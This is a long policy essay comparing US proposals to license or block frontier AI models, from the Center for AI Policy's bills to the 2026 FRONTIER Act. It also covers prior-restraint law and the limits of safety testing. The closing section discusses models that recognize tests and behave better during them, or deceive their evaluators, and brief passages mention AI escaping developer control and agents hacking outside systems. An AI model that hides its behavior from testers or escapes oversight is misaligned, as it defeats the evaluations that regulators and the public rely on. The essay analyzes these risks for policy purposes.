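Some critics wanted a stronger bill. One LessWrong reader thought some of the penalties were too weak and wanted a firm stand against dangerous open-weight models. Another objected that the bill had no plan for diplomacy, so foreign companies could still build what American companies could not. An experienced political operative whom Mowshowitz consulted found the bill professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake because an existing one could start work sooner.

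### The 2025 bill and its private auditors

The Center published its revision in April 2025, three months after Donald Trump returned to the White House with Republican majorities in both chambers of Congress. Green-Lowe called the new version more "Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law.

The biggest change in scope was an exemption for developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). Developers of narrow AI with limited applications would also be exempt. In the 2024 bill, a run costing about $1 million could trigger registration and monthly tests. The new cutoff is about a thousand times higher, though the comparison is loose because the first bill required permits only for high-concern models. The exemption would protect nearly all small companies and universities,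 but it would also exempt a dangerous model that cost $900 million to train. Like a fixed compute threshold, the cutoff would cover less as training got cheaper.

A developer above the limit would have to hire an independent auditor to certify, before deployment, that the model has adequate safeguards against catastrophic outcomes. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) suggests that "catastrophic" refers to risks that could kill millions of people or cause civilization to collapse. Job losses, bias and invasions of privacy would not count, so the auditor's task would be much narrower than a general safety review. A new Frontier AI Administration would then check the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

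Green-Lowe argued that requiring an audit before release would let auditors be more honest. Some developers already hire outside evaluators, but they don't have to, so an evaluator who asks for too much can lose the work. Many companies let evaluators see only an early version of a model or give them too little time. If the audit were required, the auditor could insist on proper access and report every concern.

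That argument holds only if the company can't find a more lenient auditor. Whether it can depends largely on who accredits and pays the auditors, which neither the Center's announcement nor Green-Lowe's essay explains. If developers chose and paid their own auditors, as they do under today's voluntary arrangements, auditors would compete for the business of the companies they judge. The FAA's delegation of checks to manufacturers' employees carries a similar risk. The main safeguard in the 2025 bill is the government office, which would judge whether each audit was accurate and complete and could block deployment if it was not satisfied. The office would get special hiring powers to recruit people qualified to review the audits. If it had to repeat much of each audit to check it, it would need nearly as much expertise as if it did the testing itself.

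The Center also published a cost estimate for the bill. Green-Lowe wrote that Claudia Wilson, a member of the policy team who trained as an economist, was helping the group estimate direct and indirect compliance costs. A $20 million audit, for example, would add 2% to the budget of a developer spending $1 billion on training, the smallest amount the bill covers. The indirect costs of waiting for a permit could be larger than the auditor's fee.

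The revision kept the other main parts of the 2024 bill, with some limits. The largest data centers would have to maintain minimum cybersecurity and verify their customers' identities. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. People could sue over an AI disaster only as a group that had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage, so 10,000 people who each lost $50,000 would not qualify, because their losses would total only $500 million. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf over major security risks.

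The emergency powers now included compensation for innocent parties. Green-Lowe expected the powers to matter mainly when a rogue AI or reckless developer needed days or weeks to do damage, since Congress would have time to respond to a much slower threat and nobody could stop a much faster one. He also thought planning ahead would make officials less likely to overreact, for instance by nationalizing all advanced AI because of a marginal threat.

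Although the 2025 bill moved detail out of the statute, one critic complained that it was still too prescriptive. A threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in its definitions, the critic said, might eventually cover models it was never meant to, or miss all the dangerous ones. The Center replied that the administrator could update the technical thresholds by regulation, for example when algorithms became more efficient. Chilson had attacked the 2024 bill for giving the agency too much freedom of this kind, so it is hard to see how any bill could fully satisfy both critics.

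Green-Lowe said of the missing diplomacy that the Center supported binding international agreements, and that these would be easier to negotiate if the United States regulated its own companies first. He also thought that better security at American data centers would slow the flow of technology to China.

### One model under both bills

Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary developer, plans a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP costing $1.2 billion. It expects to stay below the frontier because its rivals already have stronger models.

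Under the 2024 bill, Tamarack registers the run as medium-concern and starts training. On one of the listed benchmarks, the model scores 58% after a month, 71% after two and 82% after three. Because the model has reached 80%, Tamarack has to stop training and report the result. It applies for permits for its hardware, for the rest of the training run and for the weights it already holds. If the panels take the full 60 days, its chips will sit idle or be used for other work for two months. A sensible developer would try to avoid this delay by applying before training began, so many developers would probably seek permits for models that had not yet reached 80%.

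The panels approve, and Tamarack finishes the run. The model has the same flaw as the one Tamarack released under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. It can help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and its safeguards stop only 99 of 100 such requests. Tamarack applies for a deployment permit, and a new panel has 60 days to decide.

The result depends on how the agency combines the scores. If each of the eight deployment factors were worth 10 points and the pass mark were 56 out of 80, Tamarack could score 9 on seven factors, including its plans for monitoring and shutdown, and only 2 on catastrophic misuse, and still pass easily with 65. It would fail if the agency also required at least 5 points on every factor. The bill would let the agency choose either method, so Mowshowitz's unease about scoring seems justified, since good paperwork should not make up for a model that helps people create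 a pandemic.

A careful panel might avoid the problem by attaching conditions. A deployment permit covers a stated set of users, so the judges could approve the model for a few hundred companies that Tamarack has identified and make Tamarack apply again before offering it to the public.

Under the 2025 bill, Tamarack spends too much to qualify for the $1 billion exemption. The Center described permits only for deployment, so Tamarack could apparently complete the run without one, provided its data center met the security rules. It then hires an auditor to examine the finished model. An honest auditor would probably refuse to certify safeguards that someone has a 63% chance of getting past in 100 attempts. Tamarack improves them until they block 9,999 of every 10,000 requests, which cuts the chance for 100 attempts to about 1%. But someone who automated the process and made 10,000 attempts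 would again have about a 63% chance.

The auditor therefore has to decide how persistent an attacker to plan for, which the phrase "adequate safeguards" does not specify. Suppose the auditor certifies the model anyway. The Frontier AI Administration reads the audit, sees the same weakness, and requires Tamarack to suspend any user who makes repeated attempts. It issues the permit once Tamarack has done so.

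Both bills would let officials stop the release that the Blumenthal–Hawley framework might have allowed. The 2024 bill would give them a say much earlier, before the model was finished, while the 2025 bill would interrupt the company less. Either way, officials would still have to judge how much risk is acceptable, and developers may not be able to produce good enough evidence for that judgment.

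### The bills in Congress and the end of the Center

No member of Congress appears to have introduced either bill, though the Center for AI Policy offered in *Model Legislation* (2024) to help adapt parts of the text for different offices. A year later, it said it would be glad for someone to split off a small piece, with or without the Center's name attached. It acknowledged that the 2025 bill was "relatively ambitious" for Congress, but considered it close to the minimum needed to protect humanity.

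By May 2025 the center had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, according to Green-Lowe, and three offices had accepted its edits to their own bills, none of which passed. He found that staff lost interest at once if he proposed a ban on superintelligence research, but that proposing mandatory audits led to further meetings with more senior people. The closest thing to a rival proposal was a bill that a group of senators, including Mitt Romney, developed from a two-page framework in December 2024. Green-Lowe criticized it for addressing only the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction and not AI that escapes human control.

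Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass the model bill soon. He thought advocates had wasted an opportunity in the spring of 2023, when warnings from Altman and Bengio had alarmed Congress but nobody had a concrete law to offer. He wanted one ready for the next crisis. A commenter on *RTFB* had similarly defended the 2024 bill, arguing that a text too strong to pass in normal times might be useful after a disaster.

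In May 2025, Green-Lowe reported that the Center had about $150,000 left and needed at least $1.6 million a year, and that several funders who had seemed likely to support it had declined. It soon shut down for lack of funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

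## Mandatory testing and powers to block a release as alternatives to a license

Members of Congress have mostly proposed weaker measures than the Center for AI Policy's permits. The main federal bills on frontier AI since December 2024 would require tests or audits, or let officials stop a release they consider dangerous. None would make a developer wait for the government to approve each model.

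### What happens when nobody decides

A license makes it illegal to release a model until the government agrees, while a blocking power leaves release legal unless the government objects. The two give the same result if officials examine every model promptly and reach a firm view. But if an agency receives 20 models a year and has the staff to examine only 12, the developers of the other eight must wait under a license but can release their models unexamined under a blocking power.

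The burden of proof usually falls on the developer under a license and on the government under a blocking power. Congress could assign it differently, for example by letting officials block any model whose developer has not shown it to be safe.

The effect of mandatory testing depends on what follows a bad result. If a developer may release a model only after it passes, the test works as a license. If the law requires only that the model be tested, the developer can release it even after a bad result. A bill could also make a bad result grounds for officials to order a halt. The FDA's 30-day rule for human trials combines a blocking power with a waiting period.

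### Ninety days to object

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators included a power to block releases in their proposed *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, which could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations if they were general-purpose or designed for work in one of those fields.

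The office would design a test, and the developer would run it. Before deploying a model, the developer would send the office the results and a written notice. The under secretary in charge could then choose whether to start a review. Reviewers would score the results against a standard rubric, could ask for more material, and would have 90 days from the date the office accepted the notice. The under secretary could prohibit deployment after finding that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, but would have to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit. The bill does not mention an appeal to the courts, though ordinary administrative law would probably allow one.

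The test would measure a model against a "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do without a frontier model. Tamarack's virus-making model adds a lot to that baseline, unlike a chatbot that repeats a textbook. The office would still have to decide whether blocking 99 requests in 100 was enough, but it would have a rubric for the decision and the power to enforce it.

The bill is less clear about whether Tamarack could release the model during the review. It makes it illegal to deploy a model that the under secretary has prohibited, but does not expressly forbid deploying one that is under review. On a literal reading, Tamarack could release the model the day after sending its notice. That would be a serious gap for open-weight models, since an order on day 60 would come too late. The Secretary of Commerce could probably close the gap by using the bill's power to set timelines by regulation.

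Another flaw in the definition of a covered model is that it includes only models "accessible to users in the United States", which an unreleased model usually is not. A court would presumably read this as covering models that a developer plans to make accessible, since otherwise the review before deployment would rarely apply.

The sponsors described a system that would let most models go ahead. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, promised a "presumption of approval" to avoid unnecessary roadblocks. The phrase is not in the bill, but it fits a review that the under secretary can skip. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, from Senator Angus King's office, compared the process to CFIUS, the committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in American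 companies for threats to national security.

Under the bill, anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. Although the bill did not require permits, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* welcomed it as the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight of frontier AI systems." The senators introduced it on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

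### A test that no model can fail

Hawley and Blumenthal left the license out of their next Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. Government experts could then examine the model directly, whereas the Romney bill relied mainly on the developer's own results. The experts would try to get past the model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those real attackers might use.

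The bill would bar anyone from deploying a covered model without complying with these duties, and would set a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, an announcement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the bill as requiring systems to be submitted for testing before deployment.

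Nothing in the bill would let the department forbid a release because of what the tests found. After the tests, the department would give the developer a formal report on the risks, recommend ways to contain or reduce them, and use the data to advise Congress. Tamarack could hand over its weights, learn that government testers had extracted instructions for making a virus, and still put the model on sale. The report might make Tamarack more careful, because its managers could hardly claim in court later that they had not known about the risks.

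The department's power to delay a release depends on what "participate" means. If Tamarack only has to enroll and supply what the department asks for, slow testing would not delay its release. If it also has to complete the tests, the department could hold up every new model by testing slowly, since the bill sets no deadline. That would give the department much of the power of a licensing agency, with no standard for using it. The first reading seems better, because the bill requires the program to "offer" tests and does not make deployment depend on finishing them.

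The bill defines developers to include anyone taking steps to start a training run, so the department could apparently ask for code and training data before a model existed. *Review* (2025), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post on the bill, argued that these demands and the fines amounted to regulation in practice and would certainly turn into an active regulatory scheme. It also noted that the bill provided no new money.

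The bill gives some support to that prediction. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements." The secretary would also propose ways to manage artificial superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. Hawley and Blumenthal therefore seem to have postponed the license until the government has test data to base it on. Congress would still have to enact the plan, and the testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

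If Congress turned the program into a license, it would need narrower definitions. The tests would look for "adverse AI incidents", which include any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", as every chatbot sometimes does. A definition this broad does little harm in a research program, but it would be a poor standard for denying a license. The category also includes a significant erosion of healthy labor markets, which no test of a single model could measure.

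According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill's latest action was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day the senators introduced it.

### Licensed auditors in the House

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and hire government-licensed auditors every six months. Government testing would have been voluntary, and the forum's analysis lists no power to block a release. The draft would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulated how companies develop AI models.

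Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) the next month, and seem to have added a power to block releases. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places more duties on larger developers.

| Developer | Size, over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the day of its release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
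| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish a safety plan and hire an auditor each year to check compliance with it |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed auditor to assess, at least every six months, whether its safety measures are adequate |

Under the bill, a large developer would need a current registration to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but the Commerce Department could not refuse one. The bill would instead license the auditors of very large developers. These auditors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh that risk, which is close to the FDA's standard for drugs.

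The developer would still choose its auditor, but the bill would require auditors to prove that they are independent of the AI industry, to discourage lenient audits. An auditor would lose its license if models it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. In return, auditors would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes. The threat of losing a license may work better than a fine against a firm with no other business, though Commerce might hesitate to revoke one if only two or three firms were qualified.

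An unfavorable audit report would not stop a release by itself. The developer would have 14 days to tell the auditor how it planned to respond, the auditor would have seven more days to say whether the plan was adequate, and the developer could sell the model throughout. However, the bill requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so the reports might have more force later.

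Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it to keep up with better algorithms, by passing a new law.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

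Suppose the secretary preliminarily finds that Tamarack's model meets this definition. Unless the danger is too urgent, Tamarack first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. The secretary then issues a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. Tamarack has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days after that to decide. At the hearing, the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

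If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the secretary misses that deadline, the provisional order lapses, the model can go back on sale, and the secretary can't issue another provisional order without materially different facts. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding. Officials could therefore keep a model off the market for years, but they would have to keep renewing the order, whereas a licensing agency could do it by leaving an application unanswered.

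Tamarack could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. The order would normally stay in force during the case, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims.

The weakest point may be how the secretary learns that a model is dangerous. A very large developer would have an auditor with continuing access to its systems, who would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Tamarack, which spent $1.2 billion on its last training run, is probably too small to need such an auditor. Its main duty is to publish a report on the model no later than its release, so officials might not learn of the danger until the day the model is released.

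In other ways the power is broader than many proposed licenses. An order could cover training and internal use as well as release, and it would extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It apparently would not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

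The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised measures like the export control directive of June 2026. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison. According to Restrepo, three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23, 2026.

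### The Senate's duty of care

Senate negotiators were working on a different bill in September 2026. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block the release of models it deemed unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

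A duty of care applies whether or not an official has examined a particular model. Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. This would move some of the burden of proof to developers without making them wait for approval. Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable", which would determine how strict the law was. If "reasonable" meant doing what other AI companies do, the law would allow dangerous practices that were common.

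The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. The role of the courts could also make a considerable difference, because a model might stay on sale during a court case if the government needed a judge's order to block it, but would be unavailable if the government could block it first and leave the company to sue.

The senators also disagreed about testing. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wanted to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, favored a framework in which scientists at the national laboratories would test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological or nuclear weapons. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, mentioned only biological and nuclear threats. A bill limited to those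 threats would not have covered the incidents that summer in which AI agents hacked outside systems, which Rozen listed among the reasons for the senators' concern.

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the negotiations to be difficult because of the dispute over how far the bill should go, although the bill was still the most likely route to a law that year. Cruz had already canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety, according to Stan. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz told Everett and Gold he was frustrated that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election. Cantwell's framework depended on the same talks.

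### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic drafted its own bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026. According to TechSpot, the draft would let the government block a model only for severe threats, with a cutoff of more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure for property damage. A high cutoff keeps officials from interfering with ordinary products, but they would have to estimate any damage before it happened, and a developer could dispute the estimate. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft.

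Anthropic's chief executive soon asked for more, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The essay, published on November 30, also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

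Amodei also wanted a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. Under the proposed law, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the aim as preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster and faster.

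A fixed wait differs from a license or a blocking power because it does not depend on anyone's judgment of the model. It starts and ends on known dates, so a slow agency can't prolong it. A bad test result couldn't either, unless officials also had a power to block. Because the limit applies to internal research, a developer could presumably sell a model to the public while still waiting to use it in its own research. In early December the plan was still a set of principles for legislation, with no bill.

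| Proposal | When officials could stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Romney bill (2024) | If a review finds inadequate protection against weapons or cyber risks | Died when that Congress ended |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | If the developer refuses to take part in testing, whatever the results | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Great American AI Act draft (2026) | No such power listed | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
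| FRONTIER Act (2026) | If the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Referred to two House committees |
| Senate draft (2026) | If they deem the model unsafe, with details unsettled | Talks stalled in September |

### Why sponsors moved away from licensing

Sponsors have said more in favor of their own designs than against licensing, so their reasons for not proposing a license must partly be inferred. Competition with other countries was clearly one. The Romney bill opens with a call for the government to address extreme risks while keeping American companies ahead of foreign adversaries and the market open to new companies. Senate Majority Leader John Thune told reporters in September 2026 that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming the country's ability "to stay ahead in the AI race." A blocking power is easier to defend on these grounds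 than a license because it would never affect most models.

Hawley and Blumenthal gave a different reason, that regulation should be based on test results. This partly answers the objection that their 2023 framework had no safety standard. But dangerous models could legally go on sale while the government was gathering its data.

CSIS's comparison of state laws also suggests that a federal license had poor prospects, since California and New York had dropped even mandatory outside evaluation from their bills. Obernolte and Trahan seem to have reached the same conclusion, as the Future of Privacy Forum found that their June draft closely followed the state laws. But Congress did not want to leave AI unregulated either. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

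Even groups that were very worried about AI had stopped including a license in their minimum demands. In a letter of September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and organizations including the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen told Senate leaders that AI posed "plausibly existential risks to humanity." They asked for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them, but did not mention licensing. However, if a model had to meet a government standard before its release, this would work much like premarket approval, so the groups may have stopped using the term while still seeking much the same thing.

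President Trump was an obstacle to all of these designs. He suggested in mid-September that existing powers were enough, and Rozen took this as an indication that Trump would not sign new AI rules.

### The prior-restraint objection

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the Center for AI Policy's proposed permits an unconstitutional prior restraint. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance, because they let a censor suppress something before the public can judge it. If publishing a model's weights counts as speech, a law that forbids publishing them without a license would be hard to defend in court.

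The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s, the government required a license to export encryption software, and treated posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favor, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but it never ruled, because the government relaxed the rules. The panel's decision is therefore not binding, though other courts have also treated source code as speech.

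Defenders of licensing can reply that weights are different because nobody reads these billions of numbers for their ideas, and a license would address what they do when run. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted its function. The reply is even stronger when a company keeps its weights private and sells access to a chatbot, although the company might argue that the chatbot's answers are speech.

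Even if weights are speech, some licenses might survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required a state board's approval before anyone could show a film. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, decide within a short fixed period, and go to court promptly to defend a refusal. Most AI licensing proposals would fail that test, because they put the burden on the developer and make it wait if the regulator is late. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come closer to passing, since the government has the burden and the deadlines are short. But the developer has to bring the lawsuit, and might have to wait 45 days before it can raise anything except a constitutional claim.

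A power to block a release can also be a prior restraint, even without a license requirement. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court has long accepted that a few dangers are serious enough to justify stopping a publication, and its traditional example is the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Working instructions for a pandemic virus are arguably closer to that example than to a history of a war. The case is harder for a model that might produce such instructions one time in a hundred and is otherwise used for homework and software.

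Mark and Scher's doubts about model licensing therefore seem reasonable when applied to a license to publish weights. A license to train a model would probably be easier to defend, because training does not involve publishing anything.

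## Whether developers could produce the evidence a license requires

Even if a licensing law survived in court, a developer would have to show that its model was safe enough to license, and it isn't clear that anyone knows how to do that. Approval works for drugs and aircraft because it is roughly true that the product stays the same after approval, people can measure its harms, its behavior in tests predicts its behavior in use, and outsiders can judge the evidence. All four conditions are more doubtful for frontier AI, though not equally.

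Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that AI is a poor match for the "world of large samples and well-defined risks" in which approval regulation developed. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, quotes them but thinks the FAA's method might still work, and adapts it to AI. A developer planning a very large training run would first need permission to train, and would have to forecast the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator and the developer would draw up a "certification basis", a list of all the requirements for the finished model, and plan experiments to show that the model meets them. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would repeat some of them. Salvador admits that writing the list and showing that a model meets it are both "deep" challenges.

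### A product that changes after approval

Every tablet of an approved drug should contain the same compound, and an aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA's approval before it changes a certified design. An AI model is in one respect more stable than a drug or an aircraft, because its weights are a computer file that can be copied exactly.

But when someone discovers a way past a model's safeguards, the developer often alters the weights by training the model a little more, which can accidentally change other behavior. People also build new "scaffolding", which is software that prompts a model many times, connects it to tools or picks out its best answer. Auto-GPT was an early example. New scaffolding can make an old model more capable without changing its weights, so a test in January may understate what people can do with the same model in June.

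Salvador proposes licensing the model for stated conditions of use and continuing to test it. The developer would notify the regulator before retraining, rerun a sample of the original tests, and periodically test the model again with the latest scaffolding. The FDA similarly reviews new data on approved drugs every 6 to 12 months, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws lessons from the FDA for AI.

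Rechecking a sample of requirements can easily miss a problem, though. If retraining causes a model to fail one of 200 requirements and the developer rechecks 40 at random, the developer has a 20% chance of catching the failure. Rerunning every automated test would be safer and would often take little work, since most of the work goes into designing the tests.

This approach seems workable for a model that a company runs on its own computers, provided the regulator can confirm that the company is selling the version it submitted. It doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can make everyone who downloads one report that they have retrained it. A regulator would have to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that someone could cheaply make from it.

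### What testers can now measure

In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. Testers have since become much better at measuring some dangerous abilities, and hacking is probably the clearest case.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests AI models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that the models try to attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. The institute reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

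The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in, so a model has to find a route the designers did not intend (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to build with help from a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models tried it.

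| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

After twelve successes in a row, a regulator could be fairly confident that the model succeeds more than three times in four under the test conditions, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only a 5% chance of such a run. But the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

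Irregular, an outside company that tested GPT-6 Astra, also found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on a set of tasks involving real software and hardware rose from 14% to 63% for easy tasks, from 15% to 30% for medium ones and from 17% to 39% for hard ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the top category. Both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the testers' difficulty ratings evidently don't match the models' performance very well. That would be a problem for a law that required more safeguards once a model could do "hard" tasks.

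Good tests also become outdated quickly. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. The times and costs still distinguish the two Astra models, but the success rate no longer does. An agency that had written this test into its licensing rules would have had to replace it almost immediately.

### From ability to harm

A model's ability to hack only partly determines the harm it might do. A regulator would also need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards will stop them, how well real networks will resist attacks, and how much damage a successful attack will do, none of which Zero Energy measures directly.

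Some regulators do set numerical limits on risk. The FAA allows a commercial space launch only if the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast is no more than 0.0001, or one per 10,000 launches. Salvador thinks it is unreasonable to expect this precision for AI, because people poorly understand why models behave as they do and have little experience of the harms; the drug industry, by contrast, has had a century of injuries to learn from.

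Someone has to list the possible harms before anyone can measure them. One FAA rule requires a way for flight attendants to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated. The FAA has thousands of such rules, and it added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. Salvador considers compiling an equivalent list for AI perhaps the most serious obstacle to approval. Regulators may overlook a danger that nobody has seen before, or assume, as Carpenter and Ezell warned, that the worst future accident will resemble the worst past one. They may also examine each danger separately and miss two that occur together.

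One reply is that approval doesn't require exact numbers. Salvador mentions a standard under which a developer must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable and keep it below a level that nearly everyone considers unacceptable. The FDA sets no maximum rate of harm and instead weighs a drug's risks against its benefits.

A license modeled on FDA approval would require evidence of benefits. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examined how the FDA's methods might apply to AI, and one of its main lessons is that regulators need to evaluate safety and effectiveness together. It argued that AI policy has concentrated on risk and paid too little attention to whether the products work. Showing that a general-purpose model works is a large task because its benefits are spread over thousands of uses. Those benefits may also depend on the same ability that makes the model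 dangerous. For example, the ability to find unknown flaws in a network is useful to both the network's owner and a thief.

### Whether a test predicts behavior in use

Drug trials can mislead when the volunteers are younger or healthier than the patients who later take the drug. Tests of AI models may mislead for a different reason, because some models may behave better when they are being tested. Researchers have found that models can sometimes recognize a test and that their behavior may change when they do. As early as 2024, Salvador cited experiments in which chatbots deceived their evaluators.

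Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison to AI models than drugs are, because their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, whereas an AI model might learn in training to behave differently during tests without its developer intending it.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in use but hide it in tests, and that a well-behaved model always passes. If the tests never expose a model that hides its behavior, passing them leaves the chance at 10%. If they expose half of such models, passing reduces it to about 5%, and if they expose nine in ten, to about 1%. Nobody knows what share of such models the tests expose, because a model that hides successfully looks just like one that has nothing to hide. Researchers can train models to conceal an ability and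 see whether testers find it, but models that learned to hide without such training may be harder to catch.

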